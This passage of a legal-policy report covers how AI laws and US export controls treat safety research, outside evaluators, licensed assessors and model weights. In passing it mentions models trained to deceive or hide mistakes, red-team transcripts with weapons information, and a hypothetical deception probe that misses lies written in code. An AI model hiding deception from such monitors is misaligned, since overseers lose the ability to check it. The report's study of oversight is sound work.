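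For now, the fullest official explanation of the exemption is a short section of the February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. The guidelines don't explain how to apply "sole purpose" to a company or whether posting weights ends the exemption. The promised guidance may not answer these questions either, since the Commission singled out pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and medical devices as needing clarity. An example involving a model organism (an AI model deliberately trained to have a harmful trait so that researchers can study it) would help safety researchers more than another definition of research.

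### New York's exemption for universities

The RAISE Act's exemption for accredited colleges and universities in New York also covers academic work they do on the shared computers of Empire AI, a consortium the state partly funds.

The exemption applies only "to the extent" that a university is engaged in academic research, so it covers a professor's study of a frontier model but not a chatbot that the university sells to hospitals. A university can't pass its exemption to a company that takes over the model, because the company is not a university. Under the version of the act that the legislature passed in 2025, if someone transferred all intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient became the responsible developer. Without such a rule, a company that acquires a finished model could argue that it never trained one.

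An exemption for institutions is easy to check but leaves out people doing the same work elsewhere. The table uses the earlier example of a researcher who lightly fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Here, the researcher studies the altered model partly in New York and doesn't publish it.

| Who does the experiment | Can Article 2(6) apply in the EU? | Does New York's university exemption apply? |
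|---|---|---|
| University in New York | Yes | Yes |
| University in Massachusetts | Yes | Apparently not |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Yes | No |
| Independent researcher | Yes | No |
| Company safety team | Yes, if research is the model's only purpose | No |

New York's omission rarely matters at present. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $110 million at the chip price and speed assumed earlier. Hardly any nonprofit or independent researcher could pay that, and a group that only tests someone else's model isn't its developer.

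New York's university exemption would matter if courts decided that anyone who fine-tunes a model must count the compute already used to train it. The nonprofit in the table would then be a frontier developer and the New York university would not, even though both ran the same experiment. The exemption is weak evidence that compute should be counted this way. A lawyer might argue that universities would hardly need it if only a $110 million training run counted, but legislators often add exemptions to reassure groups that were never at much risk, and New York's first appeared in a version of the law with different definitions.

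The omission would also matter if a legislature copied the clause into a law with a lower threshold or a licensing requirement. A nonprofit evaluator might then need permission for an experiment that a university could run without it. Evaluators could affiliate with universities to gain the exemption, but this would add contracts and delays without making the research safer.

### Other American states

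In Illinois, the word "nongovernmental" in the definition of "person" suggests that the law does not cover government bodies. The University of Illinois, a public university, might therefore be exempt, while the private University of Chicago would not be. A court could reject this distinction because public universities are often corporations too. California's law does not expressly exempt either kind of university.

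Colorado and Texas have passed broader AI laws that don't depend on training compute. Colorado's 2024 statute on high-risk systems, SB 24-205, contained two research clauses as enacted. One protected public or peer-reviewed research in the public interest that met ethical and privacy rules. Much like Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, the other protected research, testing and development before release, except testing in real-world conditions. Both clauses applied to activities rather than institutions, so a nonprofit could use them as easily as a university.

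The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 protects researchers less directly. The state's attorney general can't seek civil penalties over an undeployed system. A defendant has a defence if it discovers a violation through testing, including red-teaming. This defence gives companies a reason to look for problems, but it doesn't give outside researchers access to their systems. Texas also has a sandbox in which approved participants can test systems under relaxed rules.

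### The enforcement record

No authority appears to have published a decision applying any of these exemptions to a real project, as most of the laws are too new. General enforcement of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), but the Act's high-risk rules and New York's law have yet to take effect.

Researchers can infer little from the absence of cases about how strictly officials will read "sole purpose" or "academic research". Wernick and Meding worry that this will become clear only after an authority pursues a researcher and the dispute goes through the European courts. A small safety group may abandon its project rather than pay for years of litigation, so the exemption could fail without producing a case.

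## When the evaluators themselves are regulated

An outside evaluator that has never trained a frontier model has almost no duties under the definitions of developer and deployment. That changes when a legislature requires developers to hire outside assessors, because it then has to decide who may do the job and what they must report. Safety work can then be regulated even if the people doing it only test other companies' models. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

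The table compares five kinds of outside check. The FRONTIER Act contains two of them, and only one requires a licence.

| Outside check | Who must arrange it | What the outsider judges | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Whether the developer obeyed the rules on safety frameworks and transparency | Any competent third party without a financial interest |
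| FRONTIER Act audit | Large frontier developers, yearly | Whether the developer followed its own framework | As in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act assessment | Very large frontier developers, at least every six months | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) and their subcontractors |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The biggest developers, every 180 days | Catastrophic risks from the models and the company's practices | Evaluators that certify themselves |
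| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed the code and have systemic-risk models | The model's systemic risks | Qualified independent evaluators, with no licence |

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance. If a developer promises in its framework to test for bioweapons knowledge before each release, the auditor checks that it ran the tests. The audit largely does not assess whether those tests would catch a dangerous model.

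A research group needs no licence to do this work. Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this condition by hiring safety researchers on contract. A small safety group knows the models but may never have done an audit, which must follow generally accepted auditing standards.

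The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. The bill doesn't define "financial interest". A group that owns shares in the developer clearly has one. It's less clear whether a research grant from the developer last year counts, since the group has no stake in the developer's profits but may hope for another grant. The audit report must disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it, which suggests that one employee's shares wouldn't automatically disqualify the whole group.

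Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. An auditor can read test records under those conditions, but an interpretability team has to run the model and save its activations, and the clause mentions neither activity. The FRONTIER Act gives its annual auditors a stronger claim to this kind of access because it covers "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials.

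The auditor's report covers the audit's methods, the developer's internal controls and any material departures from the rules, and it lists the people involved. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Auditors have no official status to lose, but a developer that dislikes the report can hire a different auditor the following year.

### Licensed assessors under the FRONTIER Act

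An IVO would have a harder job than an Illinois auditor because it would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The US House of Representatives text defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would therefore have to assess the benefits too, and few technical safety groups have experience doing that.

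To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would set out the applicant's benchmarks and methods, how the applicant will keep them up to date, and how it will recommend fixes and check that developers make them. The plan would also name any proposed subcontractors and describe the qualifications of the staff involved.

The Under Secretary must then find that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The bill doesn't define independence, and leaves the details to regulations on funding and conflicts of interest. Developers hire the IVOs, so independence can't mean having no income from AI companies. A nonprofit that relies on developers' grants or free computing credits wouldn't know whether it qualified until the regulations were written.

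The Under Secretary must also find that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models assessed reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Almost no plan could meet this standard if it is taken literally, because an assessor can recommend a fix but can't make the developer adopt it. The regulations could set a more realistic standard, but a six-person group would still struggle to write a plan that covers pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control.

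A licence gives an IVO strong access rights. A developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and may impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. If the developer materially limits access, the IVO must describe the limits in its report. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it from the government.

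The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond, and the IVO has seven days to say whether the response is adequate. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must submit a supplementary report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order.

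The regulations would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence on any of these grounds:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the industry.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It fails to meet its obligations under the Act.
- A model it verified fails to achieve acceptable risk mitigation.

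An IVO can keep its licence despite the last of these if it identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a strong reason to document the problems they find.

Revocation is also nearly the only penalty an IVO would face. The bill sets no fine for assessors, and licensed IVOs are immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim has to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some immunity, small organisations would probably stay out of the market, since no insurer is likely to cover them for a catastrophe. But immunity this broad removes most of the legal pressure on IVOs to be careful.

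### An interpretability group as subcontractor

The bill allows an IVO to subcontract part of an assessment to "an organization with specialized expertise". This is the most realistic way for a small interpretability group to take part.

Suppose a developer's main safeguard against deception is a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations and flags those that match a pattern associated with lying. An IVO hires a five-person interpretability group as a subcontractor to test whether the probe works. The group does only this part of the assessment, but it has every duty the IVO would have if it did the same work itself, including the rules on staff qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

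The group's obligations start before any testing. An IVO that already plans to use the group when applying for its licence has to name the group and describe the researchers' qualifications. One researcher used to work for the developer and still owns shares in it, so the group may have to keep that person off the project. Under the Illinois bill, disclosing the shares might be enough.

The group then needs to run the model, record its activations and change some of them to see whether the probe still responds. The bill's access clause doesn't mention weights or activations, but "systems" and "all other information reasonably necessary" should cover them. The right of access belongs to the IVO, but the group can rely on the clause that a subcontractor "shall stand in the place of the retaining IVO". It would still be wise to get the developer's written agreement.

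The tests show that the probe misses lies when the model writes in code instead of English. The IVO has to report this weakness and recommend a fix. If an earlier report had called the safeguards adequate, the seven-day deadline for a supplementary report would apply once the IVO concluded that they no longer were. The group may also have to help the IVO decide whether the finding is serious enough for a 72-hour referral, which is difficult because the group has seen only one of the developer's safeguards.

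Developers and IVOs must keep the materials supporting an assessment for at least five years and show them to the government on request. Written reports are easy to keep, but recorded activations can take up an enormous amount of storage, and keeping them creates a security risk. The regulations could let subcontractors keep only the code and a sample of the data.

The group will probably want to publish the result, because other developers may use similar probes. The confidentiality rules could prevent this, or limit the group to publishing what appears in the redacted public report. A group that depends on publishing papers may therefore prefer to test the same idea on an open-weight model, without a contract.

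The subcontractor probably doesn't need a licence of its own, though this is less clear. The bill requires the IVO to remain fully responsible for the assessment and treats subcontractors separately in the licensing plan, which would make little sense if each already had a licence. The argument for requiring one is that anyone "seeking to act as an IVO" must have a licence, and a subcontractor takes the IVO's place.

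Under that reading, the group may still lack immunity, which the bill gives to an IVO "licensed by the Under Secretary". The group could argue that it shares the IVO's immunity because it stands in the IVO's place, but the clause that puts it there goes on to mention only obligations. A small subcontractor could therefore have all the duties of an IVO without certain protection from lawsuits. Congress could fix this by adding "and its subcontractors" to the immunity clause.

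In Illinois, the same group could work for an auditor under an ordinary contract. It would mostly check whether the developer had tested and used the probe as the developer promised in its framework. If the developer promised only to run the probe, it could comply even though the probe missed half of the model's lies.

### Self-certification in Anthropic's draft

Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would have outside evaluators assess the most powerful models every 180 days. The draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank. Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.

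A small group would find this market much easier to enter than the one for IVOs, and so would a firm that knew very little about AI. Neither would have to submit a plan for approval, wait for an official to judge its independence, or hold a licence that the department could take away.

Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Suppose one evaluator charges $3 million, takes ten weeks and usually finds something to fix, while another charges $400,000, takes two weeks and rarely does. A developer that only needs a completed evaluation has a commercial incentive to choose the second.

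Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. A weak evaluation could therefore leave the department without the evidence it needed.

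The draft is at odds with Anthropic's own *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls on governments and industry to set standards for "qualified independent evaluators" and to ensure that they have funding and access to models. After the draft leaked, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said the company would revise it to clarify that states keep a role in setting evaluator standards. The revision would answer part of the criticism, but a small evaluator working for developers in several states might then have to meet several sets of standards.

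### Whether licensing would improve the checks

Licensing sets a minimum standard, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because developers would still choose their own IVOs. An IVO that wanted more business could do only the minimum its licence required. The threat of revocation discourages this, but revocation may come only after a safeguard has failed.

Paying evaluators from a common fund would address the conflict more directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators in the company, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. The FRONTIER Act does not create such a fund.

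The strongest practical objection to licensing is that too few organisations may qualify. Every very large developer would have to hire an IVO starting a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, even if that IVO could serve only one company. The bill does at least require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to entry.

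Critics of licensing also worry that it would freeze methods that are still changing quickly. An interpretability technique that looks promising when an IVO applies for its licence can be out of date a year later. The bill partly addresses this by requiring every plan to explain how methods will keep up. An IVO also loses its licence for departing from the plan only if its work materially suffers, so switching to a better technique should not put its licence at risk. But the bill calls for revocation if methods become obsolete, without first giving the IVO time to update them. That is harsher than it needs to be, though the regulations could add a period for correction.

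On balance, licensing is better than self-certification when a law requires a judgement about whether safeguards are adequate, especially if the law also prevents states from imposing stricter checks. Self-certification would be easier to defend for voluntary evaluations, where a developer gains little from hiring a lenient evaluator because few people would trust the report.

### Research without a licence

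None of these texts makes independent safety research unlawful. Illinois requires the developer to hire an auditor, but nobody needs permission to test a model. The FRONTIER Act requires a licence only to act as an IVO. A university or nonprofit could still red-team a model and publish the results. A developer could also hire an unlicensed group to test its thresholds and safeguards, since its framework has to explain how it uses third parties for that. Anthropic's draft has no licensing requirement, so it also leaves voluntary research open.

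Access is a bigger problem than permission, because unlicensed researchers would have no right to see an unreleased model or its weights. Some developers grant access voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, has offered staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR "employee-like access". *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

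The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from filling this gap. It would bar them from imposing new obligations on developers concerning outside evaluation of catastrophic risks, including access to models, weights and training data. For instance, a state could not require developers to give qualified university researchers access to their models for such evaluations. A state law that regulated only the evaluators might still be allowed, because the bill bars only new obligations on developers.

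The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further in helping outside researchers. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their systemic-risk models. Companies can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

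An evaluator qualifies if it has expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, adequate information security and a willingness to protect confidential information. A small group can qualify without applying to a regulator, but the company decides whether the group meets these conditions.

After release, signatories also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including a version with the fewest safeguards. This access is very useful for red-teaming but may be less useful for interpretability, because a company can provide it through an API, which usually doesn't expose activations.

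Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, whether legally, such as by suing them, or technically, such as by closing their accounts. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

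The promise most naturally covers evaluators who receive access under the code, and it probably doesn't protect everyone who tests a chatbot from an ordinary account. A researcher probably couldn't enforce it in court, because the code isn't a contract between the company and the researcher. A company can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025. Even so, neither the Illinois bill nor the FRONTIER Act offers outside evaluators a comparable promise. The federal immunity clause covers lawsuits over catastrophes, so it wouldn't help a researcher if a developer accused them of breaking its terms of use.

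## Export controls on model weights and technical knowledge

A researcher who needs no licence to test a model may still need one to share the results with a foreign colleague. In the US, this depends on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Most safety research needs no export licence, often because the researchers are free to publish, but some give up that freedom by contract.

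### Items, exports and deemed exports

The EAR cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets their scope, applies them to all such items in the United States and to American items abroad, with some exclusions. They also apply to certain foreign products that contain controlled American parts or whose makers used American technology.

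Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, the Commerce Control List, and gives each category a code. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as "EAR99". It usually needs no licence unless it is going to an embargoed country or a restricted recipient, or is intended for a prohibited use such as weapons development.

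| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | An item leaves the United States | A laboratory in Boston uploads weights to a server in Paris |
| Deemed export | Someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person there | An engineer in Boston shows unpublished source code to a French colleague |
| Re-export | An item subject to the EAR moves between two foreign countries | The Paris office forwards the weights to Nairobi |
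| Deemed re-export | Someone abroad releases technology or source code to a national of a third country | The Paris office shows the code to a Kenyan employee |

Talking to someone or letting them look at a screen can be a release if it reveals the technology. A deemed export counts as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons under the rules, so colleagues can share technology with them freely.

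Model weights fit these definitions awkwardly. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code, but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Weights are numbers that people can't read, so they seem more like object code. But when BIS wrote a control for weights in 2025, it classified them as technology. It has since removed that control, so a lawyer could now argue either way. The cautious assumption is that giving a foreign colleague a copy of unreleased weights is a deemed export.

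### Published information and fundamental research

Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers, as long as the author intends it to become public if accepted. Encryption software can remain controlled even after publication, a legacy of disputes that reached the courts in the 1990s.

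Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research and are "intended to be published". The idea comes from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. The directive made it national policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control of federally funded research, the government was to control it by classifying it. Berkeley Lab's staff guidance, *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, still cites the directive.

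Research is fundamental under the EAR if it is in science, engineering or mathematics, people in the field ordinarily publish and share such results broadly, and the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". The work can be applied as well as theoretical, and it doesn't have to take place at a university. Research can qualify even if no journal accepts the paper, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that they also lose the exclusion for fundamental research if they accept limits on the citizenship of the research team.

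Students of any nationality can normally take part in a university study of an open-weight model without an export licence, because the original weights are already public and the research group intends to publish what it learns. An example is a study that trains a downloaded model to hide its mistakes.

However, if the original developer gave the weights only to approved applicants and barred them from sharing copies, it didn't publish them in the legal sense, even if it calls the model "open". And if the group decides its altered model is too dangerous to post, the altered weights become subject to the EAR, although the paper does not.

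The definition does not depend on the purpose of the research, so safety research gets no special treatment. If a nonprofit evaluates an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement that lets the developer veto publication, the results aren't intended to be published and the exclusion doesn't apply. The results qualify if the developer later lifts the restriction.

The nonprofit may be able to avoid this with a narrower contract. The regulations allow a sponsor to review a paper solely to keep the researchers from inadvertently revealing proprietary information that the sponsor supplied. They also allow a temporary delay in publication to protect patent rights. A developer that pays for an evaluation is presumably a sponsor, but it is less clear whether lending a model is enough to make it one. Either way, the work can still qualify as fundamental research if the developer may remove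 its trade secrets from the paper, but not if it may suppress embarrassing findings.

The exclusion is also limited to what comes out of fundamental research. It does not cover controlled material that someone provides so that the research can take place. A professor who intends to publish everything can still need a licence to receive the material being studied.

Losing the exclusion often makes no difference, because most unpublished findings about a model's honesty or coding ability would be EAR99. It matters much more when the research involves a subject on the control list, such as pathogens, encryption or chip design. Separate controls on intrusion software can also affect researchers who use models to find security flaws.

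### The control on weights

In January 2025, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* created 4E091, the first category on the control list specifically for model weights. It covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same order of magnitude as the compute thresholds in the state laws. The rule also applied to weights produced abroad on controlled American chips, including fine-tuned or compressed versions. A foreign institute could therefore have produced a controlled item by fine-tuning a covered model for a safety experiment.

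The rule never took full practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and told enforcement staff to ignore it. But the agency didn't remove the rule from the regulations. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

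The Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued that May, confirmed that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the announcement had only created a policy of not enforcing it. For about 18 months, a laboratory that sent covered weights to a foreign partner was relying on the government not to enforce the rule.

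BIS removed category 4E091 through an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). As of December 2026, the control list therefore has no category specifically for model weights. Unreleased weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, but most are presumably EAR99. A specialised model's weights could fall into another category if they count as technology for a listed item, though nobody seems to have tested that argument.

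Congress could restore an export control. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would go well beyond 4E091 by banning exports of AI technology to China and restricting joint AI research with Chinese organisations. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

### Chips, cloud access and help for foreign users

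Controls on computing power are now much stricter than controls on weights. BIS has long required licences to send advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 it began judging applications for some of these chips case by case, instead of presuming they should be denied (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). The conditions include a cap on shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and a requirement that the buyer screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026).

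The licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered as well as where the chip is going. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that it applies to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the confirmation settled a doubt left by the retreat from the Diffusion Rule. A Chinese company's safety team in Canada therefore can't avoid the requirement by buying the chips there.

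The November 2026 rule extended the controls to remote access. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. The law firm Wiley describes the new rule as narrowing that position without fully overturning it (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

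The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which for each chip is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has 989 × 16, or about 15,800, units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At half their peak speed, that many chips would take three days to reach 10^23 operations and eight and a half years to reach 10^26.

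A Chinese safety group that rents 64 H100s for interpretability research is far below this level. But the computing power of linked data centres is added together, and if the total also combines separate customers, the group could lose access because other Chinese tenants rent thousands of chips. The group would not have to file anything itself, because whoever supplies or transfers the hardware must get the licence. Data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

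The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. A university in Singapore that wants its own cluster for safety research may therefore have to wait for its supplier to get a licence. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and researchers could use them to request an exception for small academic purchases.

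Some controls apply to the help people provide rather than to items. US persons anywhere in the world need a licence to provide certain support for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. In a May 2025 policy statement on chips used to train AI models, BIS warned that these controls can apply to training models for companies in arms-embargoed countries. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the statement among the documents that accompanied the non-enforcement announcement.

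The publication exclusions take information outside the EAR, but a contract to make a military-intelligence model more reliable can still be unlawful support, even if the contractor uses only published methods. Advising a civilian Chinese laboratory on red-teaming is different, because the laboratory's nationality alone doesn't make its work a weapons or intelligence project.

### A foreign national studying unreleased weights

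Suppose a company in San Francisco employs a researcher who is an Indian citizen on a work visa. It gives the researcher a copy of an unreleased frontier model to look for activations that accompany deception.

The company keeps the weights as a trade secret, so they are neither published nor intended for publication. The researcher's plan to publish the findings doesn't exclude the weights, because the exclusion doesn't cover material handed over for the research. If weights count as technology, the company has made a deemed export to India. It probably doesn't need a licence, because without category 4E091 the weights are most likely EAR99.

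The researcher then visits Bangalore with the weights on a laptop. If the file has end-to-end encryption that meets the regulations' standards, carrying it isn't an export. Opening it there may be an export, since the rules also cover releasing technology to oneself, but EAR99 weights would again need no licence for India. Emailing a copy to a university on BIS's Entity List, which names restricted foreign organisations, would be much more likely to need a licence, because the requirement for listed organisations often covers EAR99 items.

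The findings have a separate status. If the company lets the researcher publish freely after removing its trade secrets, there is a good argument that the findings come from fundamental research. If it decides to keep a successful deception detector to itself, the unpublished technology behind the detector is subject to the EAR. The company can share that technology with most foreign staff but has to check each recipient.

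This outcome depends on there being no control on weights. If BIS or Congress brought back a category like 4E091, it would matter most to interpretability teams if it covered deemed exports, because it could then keep foreign researchers from working with the models they were hired to study. A control only on sending weights abroad would not affect most teams.

### A red-team report with weapons information

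A red team might ask a model for help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon and record its answers. The transcripts may contain controlled technology, even if no one on the team knew the information beforehand.

The team first has to work out where the information came from. If the model only repeated textbooks and public papers, the information is published and outside the EAR. If it supplied an unpublished step in producing a listed pathogen, that step may be controlled technology. A wrong answer is probably not technology, because nobody needs it to produce anything. But it can take a specialist to recognise that an answer is wrong, so the team may have to treat a transcript as controlled until a specialist has read it.

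Other agencies' rules can also apply. The State Department controls military chemical and biological agents and the technical data about them. Its own exclusion for fundamental research covers only accredited American universities, so a nonprofit evaluator can't rely on it. The Energy Department controls technology for producing special nuclear material. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design can be secret from the moment someone creates it, even if its author never saw a classified document.

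Sending a transcript containing controlled technology to London is an export, and showing it to a foreign member of the red team in California is a deemed export. BIS requires authorisation for any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person", so a foreign tester whose own prompts draw controlled technology out of a model might be responsible for a release, even if no person disclosed it to them. How the rule applies to a model's output is uncertain, and developers would be wise to screen testers beforehand.

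A responsible team will usually publish its scores and methods but withhold the dangerous answers. The EAR still apply to the withheld answers because the team chose to restrict them, but not to the published material. Posting everything would take all the unclassified technology outside the EAR, although it could break other laws and might help someone build a weapon. This gives teams a perverse incentive to publish dangerous material, but removing the controls on withheld material would be worse, since anyone could then send weapons information abroad by calling it a safety report. A better remedy would be a standing authorisation for vetted evaluators in allied countries to exchange transcripts containing the withheld answers.

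### A joint evaluation with a foreign government

Suppose an American developer and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test an unreleased model together. The easiest arrangement is for British staff to query the model while it stays on an American server. BIS has historically not treated remote use of software as an export if the foreign user can't download it and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. The November rule's new restrictions concern large amounts of computing power for companies in arms-embargoed countries, so they shouldn't affect British testers.

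Interpretability work may require sending a model's weights to London. That is an export, but weights classified as EAR99 would normally need no licence for Britain. The test questions and answers need more care, because a biology test may contain controlled technology even though the model is unlisted.

Showing controlled technology to one of the institute's Brazilian employees in London can be a deemed re-export. BIS makes exceptions for permanent and regular staff, with conditions that vary by nationality. A visiting fellow on a six-month contract could be harder to fit within these exceptions than a permanent colleague of the same nationality.

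Publication terms can matter more than the partner's nationality. If researchers voluntarily submit their work for US government review, it still counts as intended for publication when they release it in line with that review. The regulations have no matching provision for review by a foreign government. If the British institute can block publication for security reasons, the developer has accepted a national security restriction and can't treat the results as fundamental research. The developer could avoid this by giving the institute a right to comment on drafts but not to veto publication.

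A partnership with a Chinese body would need closer checks. In March 2025, BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has hosted international discussions of AI safety, to the Entity List. Researchers can still exchange published papers with it, but sharing unpublished technology may need a licence. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends, through January 10, 2027, a rule that extends the restrictions to foreign organisations at least half owned by listed ones. Partners with such owners could become restricted when the suspension ends.

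### The NSA's request about cryptography

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography.

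The companies replied on December 5 with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

The legal status of the findings depends on what the companies have agreed to.

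| Arrangement | Status under the fundamental research exclusion |
|---|---|
| The company is free to publish and intends to | Excluded from the EAR |
| The company volunteers for US government review, then publishes as the review allows | Excluded; the position during the review is less clear |
| The company accepts an open-ended ban on publication | Subject to the EAR until the ban ends |
| The company itself decides to keep the findings confidential | Subject to the EAR until it decides to publish |

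The companies have probably put the unpublished findings in the last row by restricting access to them, even though they didn't agree to the NSA's pause. This matters more in practice than it would for most AI research, because the control list covers technology for "cryptanalytic items" (tools for defeating encryption), which could include details of a new attack. A licence exception for encryption covers many foreign employees of American companies, but it may not cover a foreign professor whom a company asks to check the mathematics.

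NSDD-189 gives the companies little protection. Its preference for classification over informal restrictions applies to federally funded research, and a company can agree to keep its own results private. The request also has a precedent from 1981, when a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily submit papers to the NSA before publication. Such review is much easier to reconcile with fundamental research than a pause is, because it ends in a decision about what the researchers can release.

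Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The export rules make it harder to avoid slowing the research. While the findings stay confidential, the companies can have their own staff and American academics check them, but many of the people best placed to repair the affected systems are foreign. A short restriction with a fixed end date would protect users while limiting how long those foreign experts are excluded.

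### Europe's exemption for basic research

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses. Its controls on technology don't apply to information in the public domain or to "basic scientific research". It defines such research as experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

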